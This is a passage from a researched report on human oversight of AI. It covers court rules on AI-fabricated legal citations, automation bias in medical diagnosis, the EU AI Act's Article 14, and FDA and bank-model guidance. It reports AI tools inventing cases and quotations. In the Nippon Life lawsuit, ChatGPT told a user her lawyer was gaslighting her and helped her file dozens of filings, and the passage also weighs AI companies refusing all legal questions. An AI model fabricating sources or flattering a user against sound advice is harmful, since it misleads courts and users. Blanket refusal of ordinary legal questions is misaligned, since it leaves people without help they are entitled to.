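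The committee's own proposal became Part 161 of the state court rules on 1 June 2026. Under the rule, as LexBlog (2026) summarises it, lawyers may use AI and need not disclose it, but must independently verify that their filings contain no invented cases, statutes or other false information. The committee's version covered only "generative AI", but the New York State Unified Court System's *Administrative Order of the Chief Administrative Judge of the Courts* (2026) defines "artificial intelligence" much more broadly, as a machine-based system that works towards objectives set by humans. A definition that broad would cause trouble in a disclosure rule, but much less in a rule that only requires lawyers to check the finished document. UNC Law Library's *Judicial Guidance on the Use of GenAI in Court* (2026) points out that Westlaw and Lexis have used AI to rank search results for decades,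 so a lawyer told to disclose any "use of AI" might have to disclose nearly all her research.

The committee presented its model rule as a reminder of existing duties, but the text goes slightly further. Federal Rule 11 requires a reasonable inquiry. Under the committee's New York model, the signer certifies that she reviewed the paper and that it contains no fabricated material. A careful lawyer who missed one fabricated quotation could meet the federal standard and still have made a false certification under the New York model.

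Judges elsewhere remain divided. Judge Dale Ho in Manhattan asks lawyers to disclose generative AI, and one Texas county court requires a licensed human to verify AI material against a source that does not use AI, according to UNC Law Library. The Illinois Supreme Court expressly permits AI, while the chief justice of Texas has said his court will discuss a complete ban. Judge Maritza Dominguez Braswell, a federal magistrate judge in Colorado, said in January 2026 that lawyers' existing duties are enough.

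A disclosure rule could help a judge with little time look hardest at the filings most likely to contain invented cases, and filling in the form might remind a lawyer to check. That warning would have helped Schwartz, who said he did not know that ChatGPT could make up a case, but it is less useful now that most lawyers have heard of hallucinations. The larger problem is that enforcing the rule requires a court to establish whether someone used AI, which it often cannot do. The Nebraska court would have had to investigate the lawyer's denial. Because it relied on the duty to verify instead, it only needed to know that the two cases did not exist.

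### Have sanctions worked?

Damien Charlotin, a researcher who teaches legal data analysis in Paris, started a database in April 2025 to find out whether hallucinations in court were a real problem. It lists decisions in cases where someone relied on material that generative AI had invented. He had found 2,334 such decisions by 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). He logged 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth by 23 November.

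Those quarters total 1,390 cases, which leaves about 940 for all the years before 2026. The problem therefore grew quickly for well over two years after *Mata*, while judges were fining lawyers and newspapers were reporting the fines. The quarterly number of cases then fell by 19 per cent from the first quarter of 2026 to the third. The fourth quarter was on course for about 200 cases, though that figure may rise as Charlotin finds decisions he has missed.

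Charlotin attributes the decline mostly to better AI models and products. "Hallucinations are mostly a technical issue," he told Robert. The timing supports his explanation, since courts could impose sanctions throughout the rise. Fines also deter people mainly when they know they are taking a risk, and lawyers who believe the cases are real do not expect to be caught. But nobody knows how many invented citations lawyers would have filed if Castel and other judges had not sanctioned them, so the figures do not prove that sanctions had no effect.

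The total is also hard to interpret. Clio compared an earlier count of more than 955 US cases with the roughly 40 million American cases filed since January 2023, and got a rate of one in 41,000. That supports Charlotin's view that there are not many, all things considered. But many of those 40 million cases probably never involved an AI-drafted brief, and nobody knows how many did. The database can include only errors that somebody caught, and its coverage is best in the United States, where court records are easiest to get. In Britain, a barrister's separate tracker reached 100 cases in October 2026. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) counts suspected cases as well as confirmed ones.

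Sorting the cases introduces further errors. A researcher at Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (Stanford CIS, 2025) filtered Charlotin's US entries for lawyers and legal staff and got 117. Only three were wrong, two because they involved people without lawyers and one because it was a duplicate. A different tracker, run by Axis Intelligence, made a worse error in the Nebraska case. It listed generative AI as the system involved even though its own entry recorded the lawyer's denial.

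A fall in recorded cases could also mean that the remaining errors are harder to spot, if more of them are now the false quotations that Elrod described in *Fletcher*. *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) calls such errors difficult to discover.

Opposing lawyers and judges do much of the work of finding errors they did not make. In a New York foreclosure appeal, the lender's lawyers found six nonexistent cases in the borrower's opening brief. The borrower's lawyer first blamed citation or formatting errors and then filed more fake citations, for a total of 23, according to the New York State Bar Association article *Beyond the Mirage*. In a federal court in the same state, magistrate judge Lee Dunst found five invented cases in one motion. He complained that he had to survey the law on AI misconduct when he should have been "resolving a routine matter of civil procedure", as Bloomberg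 Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* reports. Once somebody finds an error, the court can see from the signature who is responsible, but the signer covers the other side's costs of finding it only if a judge orders it.

### When the judge signs

In July 2025 two federal judges withdrew rulings that contained AI errors. Julien Neals of New Jersey had refused to dismiss a securities suit against the drug company CorMedix, in an opinion that included invented quotations and misstated the outcomes of other cases. A defence lawyer wrote to him about the mistakes. Henry Wingate of Mississippi had temporarily blocked a state law on diversity programmes in public education, in an order that named plaintiffs who were not in the case and quoted words that the law did not contain. In October both judges explained the errors to Senator Charles Grassley. An intern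 in Neals's chambers had used ChatGPT, one of Wingate's law clerks had used Perplexity, and both drafts had gone out before the usual review.

Nobody doubted that these rulings were the judges' own, just as LoDuca was held responsible for the AI-assisted draft that he signed and somebody else wrote. But Rule 11 applies to what lawyers and parties file, and no equivalent rule lets a litigant seek a fine against a judge. Judges are also generally immune from paying damages for their rulings. A litigant can appeal, file a misconduct complaint, or ask the judge to reconsider, but asking for reconsideration means accusing the person who is still deciding her case.

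A false citation in a brief also has no effect until a judge believes it, but an order can take effect as soon as the judge issues it. Wingate's order had already suspended part of a state law. The assumption of inertness, one of the five, therefore fits a lawyer's draft better than a judge's signed order.

American trial judges often sign orders written by the winning side, so a lawyer's error can end up in a court order. In 2025, the Georgia Court of Appeals threw out a trial court's order in a divorce case, *Shahid v. Esaam*, that relied on cases that did not exist. The appeals court noted that the husband's lawyer had apparently prepared the order. It fined her $2,500 after she cited more fake cases on appeal, while the trial judge who had signed the order paid nothing.

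Courts have responded with internal policies. New York's took effect in October 2025 and covers judges and all other court staff. It requires them to complete training, use only approved AI products and review the output thoroughly. Its guiding principles describe AI as an assistive tool and never a substitute for human judgment. The policy also warns that general-purpose programs are unsuitable for legal research, although the first list of approved products included ChatGPT. NYSBA's *AI and the Courts* observes that this policy and Part 161 both largely reflect ethical duties that judges and lawyers already had. The two groups have similar duties, but judges have no opponent who can ask for a penalty when they neglect them.

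### People without lawyers

Hicks (2026) reports in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* that most of the decisions in Charlotin's database involve people representing themselves. These people sign their own filings, and Rule 11 applies to them too. Without a chatbot, many of them would have no help at all.

The New York committee seems to have held two views of unrepresented people. When it defended its model rule, it did not expect them to have difficulty understanding that they must review their papers. Elsewhere in the same report, its subcommittee on access to the courts warned that a polished, authoritative-looking brief is especially tempting to somebody with no legal training, and that such people may not know the rules of procedure. These views are compatible, because a person may understand that she has to check a brief and still be unable to do it. She can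 look up whether a case exists, since free websites hold many court decisions and Hicks's organisation, the Free Law Project, builds free tools for the purpose. It is much harder for her to judge whether a real case supports her argument, or whether the argument will hurt her. Experiments suggest that even trained people check AI less well than this rule requires.

Judges have struggled with how to treat people who represent themselves. The committee found that judges usually only warn them, but a Missouri appeals court dismissed one such person's appeal and imposed a $10,000 sanction, twice what Castel had imposed on two lawyers and their firm. Leniency leaves the other side to bear the cost, while a large fine punishes someone for lacking a skill that lawyers spend years learning.

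Nippon Life, an insurer that bore such costs, is trying to recover them from the software's maker instead. Graciela Dela Torre, a former Nippon employee, settled a disability claim against the company in January 2024. According to Nippon, whose account no court has yet tested, she later asked her lawyer about reopening the case, and he told her that the release she had signed ruled this out. She uploaded their correspondence to ChatGPT, asked whether he had been "gaslighting" her, and got the answer that he had. She then dismissed her lawyers and used ChatGPT to write two lawsuits and more than 60 filings, including one with an invented citation.

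Nippon sued OpenAI in federal court in Chicago in March 2026 (Pierga 2026, *GPT, Esquire*). Nippon accuses the company of interfering with the settlement, helping Dela Torre abuse the legal process and practising law without a licence.

OpenAI asked the judge to dismiss the suit in May, with an argument that treated ChatGPT almost purely as a tool. It told the court that Dela Torre was "entitled to use ChatGPT as a tool" and that whether she made appropriate arguments was "a question of her actions" for the judge in her own cases to decide, according to RTÉ's *OpenAI says ChatGPT is not a lawyer, asks to dismiss lawsuit*. OpenAI added that ChatGPT is not a person and has no legal knowledge or skill, and that users agree not to rely on it in place of professional advice.

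Nippon, the insurer, accepts the word "tool" but argues that product liability law then makes OpenAI responsible for ChatGPT. It also argues that the way OpenAI trained the model showed an intent to interfere. Kalish (2026), in *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work*, thinks OpenAI is inconsistent when it praises ChatGPT for widening access to justice but describes it as a predictor of words that cannot give legal advice. Both claims could be true, since a book of legal forms also helps people without giving legal advice. Unlike such a book, however, ChatGPT processed Dela Torre's letters and produced responses that supported her against her lawyer.

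Kalish also thinks that a friend without a licence who gave her the same advice would clearly have broken the law. Whether a company breaks the law by giving such advice through a chatbot is less clear, partly because of the statute Nippon chose. Illinois has a 1917 statute that bars corporations from providing legal services, which seems the natural one to use against OpenAI, but Nippon relied on an older statute written for unlicensed individuals.

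The case is not ideal evidence that people without lawyers cannot check AI, because Dela Torre had one. If Nippon is right, her lawyer had given her the correct answer before she asked the chatbot, and she rejected it. A ruling for Nippon could lead AI companies to refuse all legal questions, which would hurt people who have nobody else to ask. A ruling for OpenAI would leave Nippon to seek its costs from Dela Torre, who may be unable to pay them. The case was still pending in October 2026.

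## Can the user check the output?

A legal citation is among the easiest kinds of AI output to check, because the user can look up the case in a database. Most professional work has no such database. A doctor who asks a language model for a diagnosis can only compare its answer with her own reasoning, which she was hoping to improve on. Medicine also offers the best evidence on checking, because researchers can put deliberate errors into the advice and count how often doctors follow them.

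### What checking requires

A person checking an AI system's output needs time, the knowledge to recognise an error, a view of their own that the output has not already shaped, and the power to reject the output without suffering for it. A radiologist at the end of a long list may know what a tumour looks like but have only seconds for each scan. A patient using a chatbot has plenty of time but no medical training. An official may see that a risk score is wrong but still need a supervisor's permission to ignore it.

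Even a good checker misses some errors, and the chance of missing at least one grows with the number of citations. Suppose, as an illustration, that 2 per cent of the citations a language model produces are false and that errors are independent. A brief with 30 citations then has a 45 per cent chance (1 − 0.98³⁰) of containing at least one false citation. A checker who catches 80 per cent of errors cuts the error rate to 0.4 per cent, which still leaves an 11 per cent chance (1 − 0.996³⁰). A firm that checked and filed 100 such briefs would expect about 11 to contain a false citation. To bring the chance below 1 per cent per brief, the checker would have to catch more than 98 per cent of errors.

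A model that made a fifth as many errors would help as much as this checker. Adding a second checker that also caught 80 per cent would reduce the chance that a brief still contains an error to about 2 per cent, but only if the two checkers tended to miss different errors. If both overlooked the same subtle misquotations, the second would add nothing. Errors probably also cluster, since a model that invents one case may invent several for the same brief. Fewer briefs would then contain errors, but those briefs would contain more of them.

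The calculation treats the checker's 80 per cent as fixed. In practice, people can become worse at spotting errors once they have seen the machine's answer.

### Experiments with wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion when one's own judgment or other evidence should prevail. In a randomised trial in Pakistan between June and August 2025, 44 doctors had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, and about 70 per cent did, according to NEJM Clinician. Half the doctors had access to error-free recommendations. For the other half, the researchers deliberately put errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

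*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that doctors who were offered error-free advice scored an average of 84.9 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, while those offered flawed advice scored 73.3 per cent. The first group got the leading diagnosis right in 90.5 per cent of cases and the second in 76.1 per cent. The flawed advice had planted errors in three of the six cases. If both groups did equally well on the other three, the second group was about 29 percentage points less accurate than the first on the leading diagnosis in the cases with errors.

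The trial had no group working without AI, so some of the gap may come from the second group not receiving correct advice rather than from wrong advice misleading it. The trial also had no untrained doctors, so it can't show whether the course helped. It does show that doctors were still vulnerable to wrong advice after 20 hours of training.

An earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues found a much larger effect. According to *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product but that the researchers had made up. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists gave the right rating for about 80 per cent of mammograms when the suggestion was right and 20 per cent when it was wrong. For the most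 experienced, the figures were 82 and 46 per cent. The experiment shows that wrong suggestions can mislead radiologists, but not how often this happens at work, because real products make far fewer errors.

In a July 2026 study in *Radiology*, Yan Chen of the University of Nottingham and colleagues had ten mammography readers examine 60 cases alone and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI product that marked suspicious areas. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that, of the 14 cancers the AI missed, the typical reader caught 71 per cent when working alone and 39 per cent with the AI.

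The same readers coped well with the AI's false alarms, clearing 39 per cent of the healthy scans it had wrongly marked, compared with 21 per cent when they read those scans without its help. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) describes the usual distinction between errors of commission, in which people follow bad advice, and errors of omission, in which they miss a problem that the machine did not flag. Chen's readers mostly made errors of omission. A reader can inspect a mark on a scan, but to find a problem the AI missed, she has to search the whole image as though the AI were not there. Chen's study was small, and the researchers chose cases with an unusually high proportion of AI errors.

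The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if doing so took extra work, or if they already thought well of AI. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists, finds earlier research divided on the effect of time pressure and suggests that it may depend on the task.

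People's work can also mislead whoever checks it, as when a partner reviews a junior lawyer's memo. Sánchez cites an experiment in which doctors received the same wrong advice, labelled as coming from either an AI system or a human expert, and their accuracy fell by a similar amount in both cases. An AI system's errors can spread further, however, because an organisation can use one system for thousands of decisions and repeat the same error in many of them.

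### Rejecting good advice

People also reject correct answers from machines. In a trial by Goh and colleagues, which Sánchez describes, 50 doctors worked through complex written cases using either ordinary reference sources alone or those sources and GPT-4. The median score was 74 per cent without GPT-4 and 76 per cent with it, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 working alone scored 92 per cent. The trial did not measure why GPT-4 helped the doctors so little, but Goh and colleagues suggested that some wrote poor prompts or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* reports that a later randomised trial found a modest improvement from GPT-4.

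*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) found that numerical AI predictions did not improve radiologists' performance on average. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight. They also treated the predictions and their own judgments as independent evidence, although a person and a program using the same image will often agree for the same reasons.

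*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) provides the broadest evidence on this point, though it is now somewhat old. It pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two working alone. The combination tended to beat both when people were better than the AI, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. Losses were concentrated in tasks that involved making a decision, while tasks that involved creating something showed more promise.

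Most of those experiments predate today's language models, so their averages are weak evidence about current products. But the pattern fits Goh's trial, and it is a problem for any rule that relies on a human check. As a system improves, a larger share of the reviewer's corrections will be mistakes unless she can tell which outputs are wrong. An institution may still want to keep her to spot a rare catastrophe or to give the affected person someone to appeal to, but it can't assume that her review makes the average decision more accurate.

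### Loss of skill

Someone who uses AI every day might also lose the knowledge needed to check it. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, which are growths that can turn into cancer. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) summarises a study by Budzyń and colleagues in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*. Four Polish centres introduced software that marks possible growths on the screen, and used it for some colonoscopies but not others. The researchers compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before the software arrived with 648 done without it in the three months after. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The share of procedures in which they found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent.

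Other changes at the centres could explain the fall. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, told Science Media Centre Spain (2025) that the number of colonoscopies had nearly doubled, from 795 to 1,382, and that busier doctors might have missed more. Zhou notes that the study did not report how long doctors spent examining the bowel, which strongly affects what they find. But the later patients included more men, who are more likely to have adenomas, so detection should have risen, if anything. The study found no significant change in advanced adenomas or cancers.

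A Norwegian trial published in June 2026 found no lasting loss of skill. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) covers 5,013 colonoscopies by 13 doctors before they had AI, while they used it, and after they stopped. The trial measured the share of procedures that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. Among the seven less experienced doctors, the rate rose from 31.9 to 39.5 per cent with AI and was 36.3 per cent afterwards. Among the six experienced doctors, it changed little, from 28.3 to 26.7 and then 27.2 per cent. After adjusting for differences between patients, there was no significant change between the first phase and the last in either group.

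Both results may be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients when researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may disappear once doctors stop using AI. The Norwegian measure also excluded polyps under 5 millimetres, so it could have missed a decline in finding them. Three of the less experienced doctors performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase, which makes that group's final figure uncertain.

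If the loss of skill is temporary, a hospital should worry less about doctors' careers than about their ability to check the AI. Doctors supervise AI while they are using it, which is when the Polish study found their unaided detection was weakest.

### Where supervised AI worked

Swedish breast screening provides the best evidence that people and AI can do better together. In the MASAI trial, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two methods of reading mammograms. In the usual method, two radiologists read every scan. In the other, an AI system gave each scan a risk score that determined whether one or two radiologists read it, and marked suspicious areas for them (Lund University, *AI support in breast cancer screening*).

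Radiologists using AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 with standard reading, and had 44 per cent less reading to do. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, *The Lancet*, January 2026) reports the final results. AI-supported screening caught 80.5 per cent of cancers, and standard screening caught 73.8 per cent. Both correctly cleared 98.5 per cent of women without cancer.

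The trial mainly tested whether more cancers would turn up between screening rounds with AI than without it, which would suggest that radiologists had missed them. The rates were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. Lund University presents this as 12 per cent fewer such cancers, but the difference could be due to chance. The researchers established that the AI method was not meaningfully worse on this measure and required less work. They did not measure deaths from breast cancer.

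Several features of the task probably helped. The radiologists only had to decide whether a scan looked suspicious enough to call the woman back. The AI pointed to a place on the image that a specialist could inspect in seconds. A second radiologist read the scans with higher risk scores, so the scans where an error was most likely to matter got more human attention. The researchers also waited two years to see which women developed cancer, so they could count mistakes that nobody had noticed at the time.

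Sánchez contrasts this with open-ended diagnosis, where the AI offers a conclusion in fluent prose and checking it takes much the same reasoning as diagnosing from scratch. He presents the contrast as a hypothesis, since no trial has tested it directly. It fits research cited in *Trusting the Tool*, which found that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the answer is easy compared with solving the problem. When checking is hard, an explanation can make people trust the machine more. A narrow visual task doesn't guarantee success either. EMJ's *AI Speeds Chest X-Ray Reading but Not Accuracy* describes four commercial products that saved some radiologists 6 to 17 seconds per X-ray but didn't improve their accuracy.

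MASAI and Chen's experiment both concern mammography, and their results are compatible even though Chen's readers did badly when the AI missed a cancer. Chen's AI missed 14 of the 40 cancers in the test set. If an AI misses few cancers and catches many that people overlook, radiologists can do better with it than without it, even if they seldom correct its misses. MASAI therefore shows that a well-designed screening programme can work, but not that the radiologists could reliably catch the AI's errors. Institutions assume that users can do this when they treat AI as just another tool and hold the user responsible.

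### Blame without control

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares the human operator of an automated system to the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the driver. The operator takes the blame for harm they could not have prevented, which protects the technology's reputation. One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. The autopilot disconnected after ice blocked the speed sensors, and the pilots had to fly by hand in conditions for which automation had given them little practice. Public accounts focused more on the pilots' errors than on the system that had put them in that position.

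Doctors could end up in a similar position. Sánchez explains that a doctor who follows a wrong AI recommendation may be liable for the misdiagnosis, while one who rejects a correct recommendation may be liable for ignoring available information. He cites a September 2026 article in which Sokol reports that the body handling negligence claims for England's National Health Service has received its first claims naming AI as a possible factor. Sokol advises doctors to record why they accept or reject an AI recommendation. This record would help a careful doctor defend herself, but it would not help her detect an error she had no way to see.

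Someone who works with AI is in Elish's crumple zone only if they lacked the time, knowledge, independence or power to do better. The lawyer in *Fletcher* could have checked her quotations, so Elish's idea does not excuse her.

Individual users cannot detect some failures. Before anyone had independently evaluated it, hundreds of US hospitals adopted the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns staff that a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Researchers who tested it on 38,455 hospital stays found that it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88 per cent of its alerts were false. Sánchez points out that staff see alerts for one patient at a time and cannot judge a system's accuracy across many patients. The courts that relied on Horizon, the UK Post Office's accounting system, had the same difficulty because they saw one case at a time.

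Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examines 41 such policies and argues that requiring human oversight can make matters worse. Many of the policies allow governments to use a controversial algorithm on condition that a person supervises it. The evidence suggests that people cannot supervise algorithms in the way these policies expect. The condition therefore reassures the public without protecting it, and makes it easier for an agency to adopt a flawed system. It also shifts responsibility to the employee supervising the system, away from the officials who chose it and the company that sold it.

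A commercial algorithm for choosing which patients needed extra care illustrates his concern. Its developers used past health spending as a measure of illness. Hospitals and insurers had spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the algorithm picked too few Black patients. In a simulation by Obermeyer and colleagues, described by Sánchez, replacing spending with a direct measure of illness raised the Black share of selected patients from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. A nurse who carefully checked one patient's score would have found that it matched the patient's spending and would have had no reason to object.

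Human review can add to such a disparity. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes an experiment in which a risk score did not make people's decisions more accurate and, in some conditions, widened the racial gap in those decisions.

Green would make agencies justify using an algorithm before they adopt it, produce evidence that the proposed oversight works, and then submit the plan to public review. MASAI comes close to meeting the requirement for evidence, since the researchers measured the whole arrangement before most Swedish regions adopted it. But review in advance can't catch individual cases that nobody foresaw, so Green's argument is stronger against relying on a human reviewer as the only safeguard than against having one.

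### Can institutions repair oversight?

Defenders of human oversight can reply that most of the experiments tested bad oversight. Chen's readers worked without a second reader, and Dratsch's radiologists saw the suggestion before committing to an answer. Better training, design and staffing might fix this.

The best-supported remedy is to have people decide before they see the AI's recommendation. *Trusting the Tool* lists this among the measures that reduce over-reliance. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes a proposed workflow in which radiologists first read each scan unaided and record their impression, and also study common AI errors. This protects their independence but takes time. MASAI reduced reading by 44 per cent by giving many scans to one radiologist instead of two, and a hospital that added an unaided first look to every scan would lose some of that saving.

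The evidence for training is weaker. The Pakistani course did not protect its graduates, though they might have done worse without it. Warnings can also make people distrust correct advice, which would have been the wrong lesson for the doctors in Goh's trial.

Staffing and monitoring are up to the employer. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* calls oversight "an organisational design problem before it is an interface one". Sánchez proposes that hospitals track how often doctors override the AI and test how well they perform without it. Nobody has yet shown that these measures improve safety, but they would at least reveal a reviewer who never disagreed with the AI. A hospital can do all this for mammography, where it eventually learns who had cancer, but oversight is much harder to fix when nobody finds out which decisions were wrong.

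### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act is unusual because it names automation bias. Article 14 applies to high-risk AI systems, which include many used in hiring, education, policing and medical devices. It requires the provider, roughly what this account calls the developer, to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, the provider must enable those people to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. It must also enable them to "remain aware" of the tendency to rely too much on that output.

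The Article covers knowledge and the power to reject an output, and its language on automation bias addresses independence, but it doesn't mention time. The European Commission's *Article 26* separately requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A court could read "support" to include a reasonable workload, but the text does not require one.

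Article 14 also requires at least two competent people to separately confirm a match from remote biometric identification, such as face recognition at a distance, before a deployer acts on it. This resembles the second checker in the citation example. EU or national law can waive the requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum where lawmakers consider it disproportionate.

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe the AI Act is the first EU law to name a cognitive bias explicitly. They criticise it for placing the explicit duty concerning automation bias on providers, who control the interface and the instructions, when deployers control workload, staffing and much of the training. They argue that courts could plausibly read a similar duty for deployers into Article 26. They also fear that providers will treat a warning in the manual as enough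 to meet the requirement. The Pakistani trial suggests that a warning might achieve little, since the doctors in it still showed automation bias after 20 hours of instruction.

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for most high-risk systems, but EU lawmakers postponed them that summer. The Council of the EU's *Timeline* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The law firm Cooley places medical devices in the later group. Cooley adds that the same reform softened companies' general duty to ensure that their staff understand AI, and now has the Commission and national governments help companies develop that understanding.

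Proving a breach will be difficult. Laux and Ruschemeier note that one wrong decision rarely shows automation bias, because a person can agree with a machine for good reasons and still be mistaken. In a hiring decision, people may not agree on what the right answer was. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on experts who examine the conditions reviewers worked under, including when they made their decisions. Article 26 requires deployers to keep the automatic system logs they control for at least six months. Those logs might show, for example, that a reviewer approved 200 recommendations in an hour.

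## Regulators and the assumption of a fixed purpose

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act applies only to high-risk systems, and whether a system is high-risk depends mainly on what it is for. A program that ranks job applicants is normally high-risk, while one that sorts holiday photographs isn't, even if both run on the same model. Many other regulators start from a product's purpose, which assumes that somebody can state that purpose in advance.

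Regulators usually begin with a product's intended purpose, which they take largely from the maker's labels, instructions and advertising. The purpose determines how strict the rules are. The maker, the regulator or an outside body then tests whether the product is safe and effective for that purpose. A hospital or bank that buys the product still has its existing duties when using it, such as treating patients competently or lending fairly.

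This works well for a thermometer, because the maker can test it against known temperatures and doesn't have to consider unrelated uses. The method also lets people who understand medicine regulate medical software. But it gives makers some control over how strictly they are regulated, because they write the label.

### Software that advises doctors

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. Riskier devices need the agency's permission before sale. In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress exempted some software that advises clinicians. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) and Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) describe the exemption, which has four criteria:

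1. The software does not process or analyse a medical image, or a signal from a laboratory test or a monitor.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's record or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports a health professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that the maker does not intend her to rely primarily on the software.

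The first criterion would make the mammography AI in the Swedish screening trial a device in the United States, however easily a radiologist could check its marks. The fourth makes regulation depend on whether the user can check the output, so Congress in effect treated the user's check as a substitute for assessment in advance. If a program recommends a lower dose of a drug because a patient's kidneys are weak, and shows the test result and the dosing guideline, the doctor can read both and decide for herself. If the program gives only the dose, she has nothing to review, and the FDA has to examine the product before she uses it.

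The weakness of this arrangement is that the fourth criterion concerns what the maker intends doctors to be able to do, not what they actually do. In the Pakistani trial, even doctors trained to critically review ChatGPT's recommendations did worse when these contained errors. Language models can also give fluent reasons for any recommendation, but those may not be the reasons that produced it. A doctor can judge whether the stated reasons are medically sound, which may be enough, but she can't tell what the model overlooked.

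On 6 January 2026 the FDA replaced its 2022 guidance on the exemption. According to Covington, critics of the older version, including the chairman of the Senate health committee, had argued that it imposed conditions Congress never wrote. Under the 2022 guidance, software that gave a doctor one specific recommendation rather than a set of options was generally a device. The FDA now does not intend to enforce the device rules against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. Requiring a program to list bad alternatives makes little sense, but a doctor ought to check whether the option it recommends is the only good one.

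Haynes Boone's *A New Era for Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) says the overall framework is intact, while McDermott Will & Schulte's *FDA loosens the reins* (2026) stresses that more products can now reach the market without FDA review. Both are accurate, because the four criteria have not changed but the FDA will enforce the device rules against fewer products. JD Supra's *"Deregulation" on the Menu* reports that the day after issuing the guidance, the FDA withdrew a separate document on the clinical evaluation of software.

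The FDA's commissioner presented the January changes as a way to promote AI innovation. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, point out that the guidance never specifically mentions AI and that the agency issued it without asking for public comment. Leaving AI out is consistent with a method based on purpose, since the same four criteria apply to a language model and to a simple program that looks up drug interactions.

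The exemption covers only software for health professionals. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) confirms that software for patients and caregivers can still be a device. This follows from the fourth criterion, because most patients lack the training to review a medical recommendation.

### Updates after approval

A test before sale shows how well a product worked on the day of the test. A maker that significantly changes an approved device normally has to apply to the FDA again, which is a heavy burden if it retrains the device's software every few months. In December 2022 Congress authorized the FDA to approve future changes along with the device, through a predetermined change control plan.

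Under the FDA's guidance, the plan describes each intended change, explains how the maker will develop and test it, and assesses its risks. The maker can then release those changes without a new application. A company whose software finds bleeding in brain scans might plan to retrain it on images from another brand of scanner. The company could commit to releasing the new version only if it caught at least as many bleeds as the old one in a fixed set of test scans, with no more false alarms. It could not use the plan to make the software look for tumours, because every change has to stay within the device's intended use.

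EU lawmakers adopted a similar solution. Under Article 43 of the AI Act, a high-risk system that keeps learning does not need a new assessment for changes that its provider specified at the initial assessment.

Plans like these suit a maker that controls its own updates. A company that builds a medical product on another firm's language model may not know what changed when that firm replaces the model. The company can keep using the old version while the firm still offers it, but after that it has to test the replacement, and it may not have predicted any of the differences.

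### Bank models

US bank supervisors have long applied much the same method to mathematical models. Their 2011 guidance called for banks to validate each model for its particular use and to have someone independent challenge it. A bank can check a model that predicts mortgage defaults by examining the theory behind it and later comparing its predictions with which borrowers stopped paying.

In April 2026 three federal agencies replaced that guidance. *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, defines a model as a complex method that uses statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into quantitative estimates. The new guidance still covers validation and monitoring, including for vendor products, but it sets no enforceable standards, and the agencies will not criticise a bank for departing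 from it. It excludes generative AI and AI agents because they are "novel and rapidly evolving".

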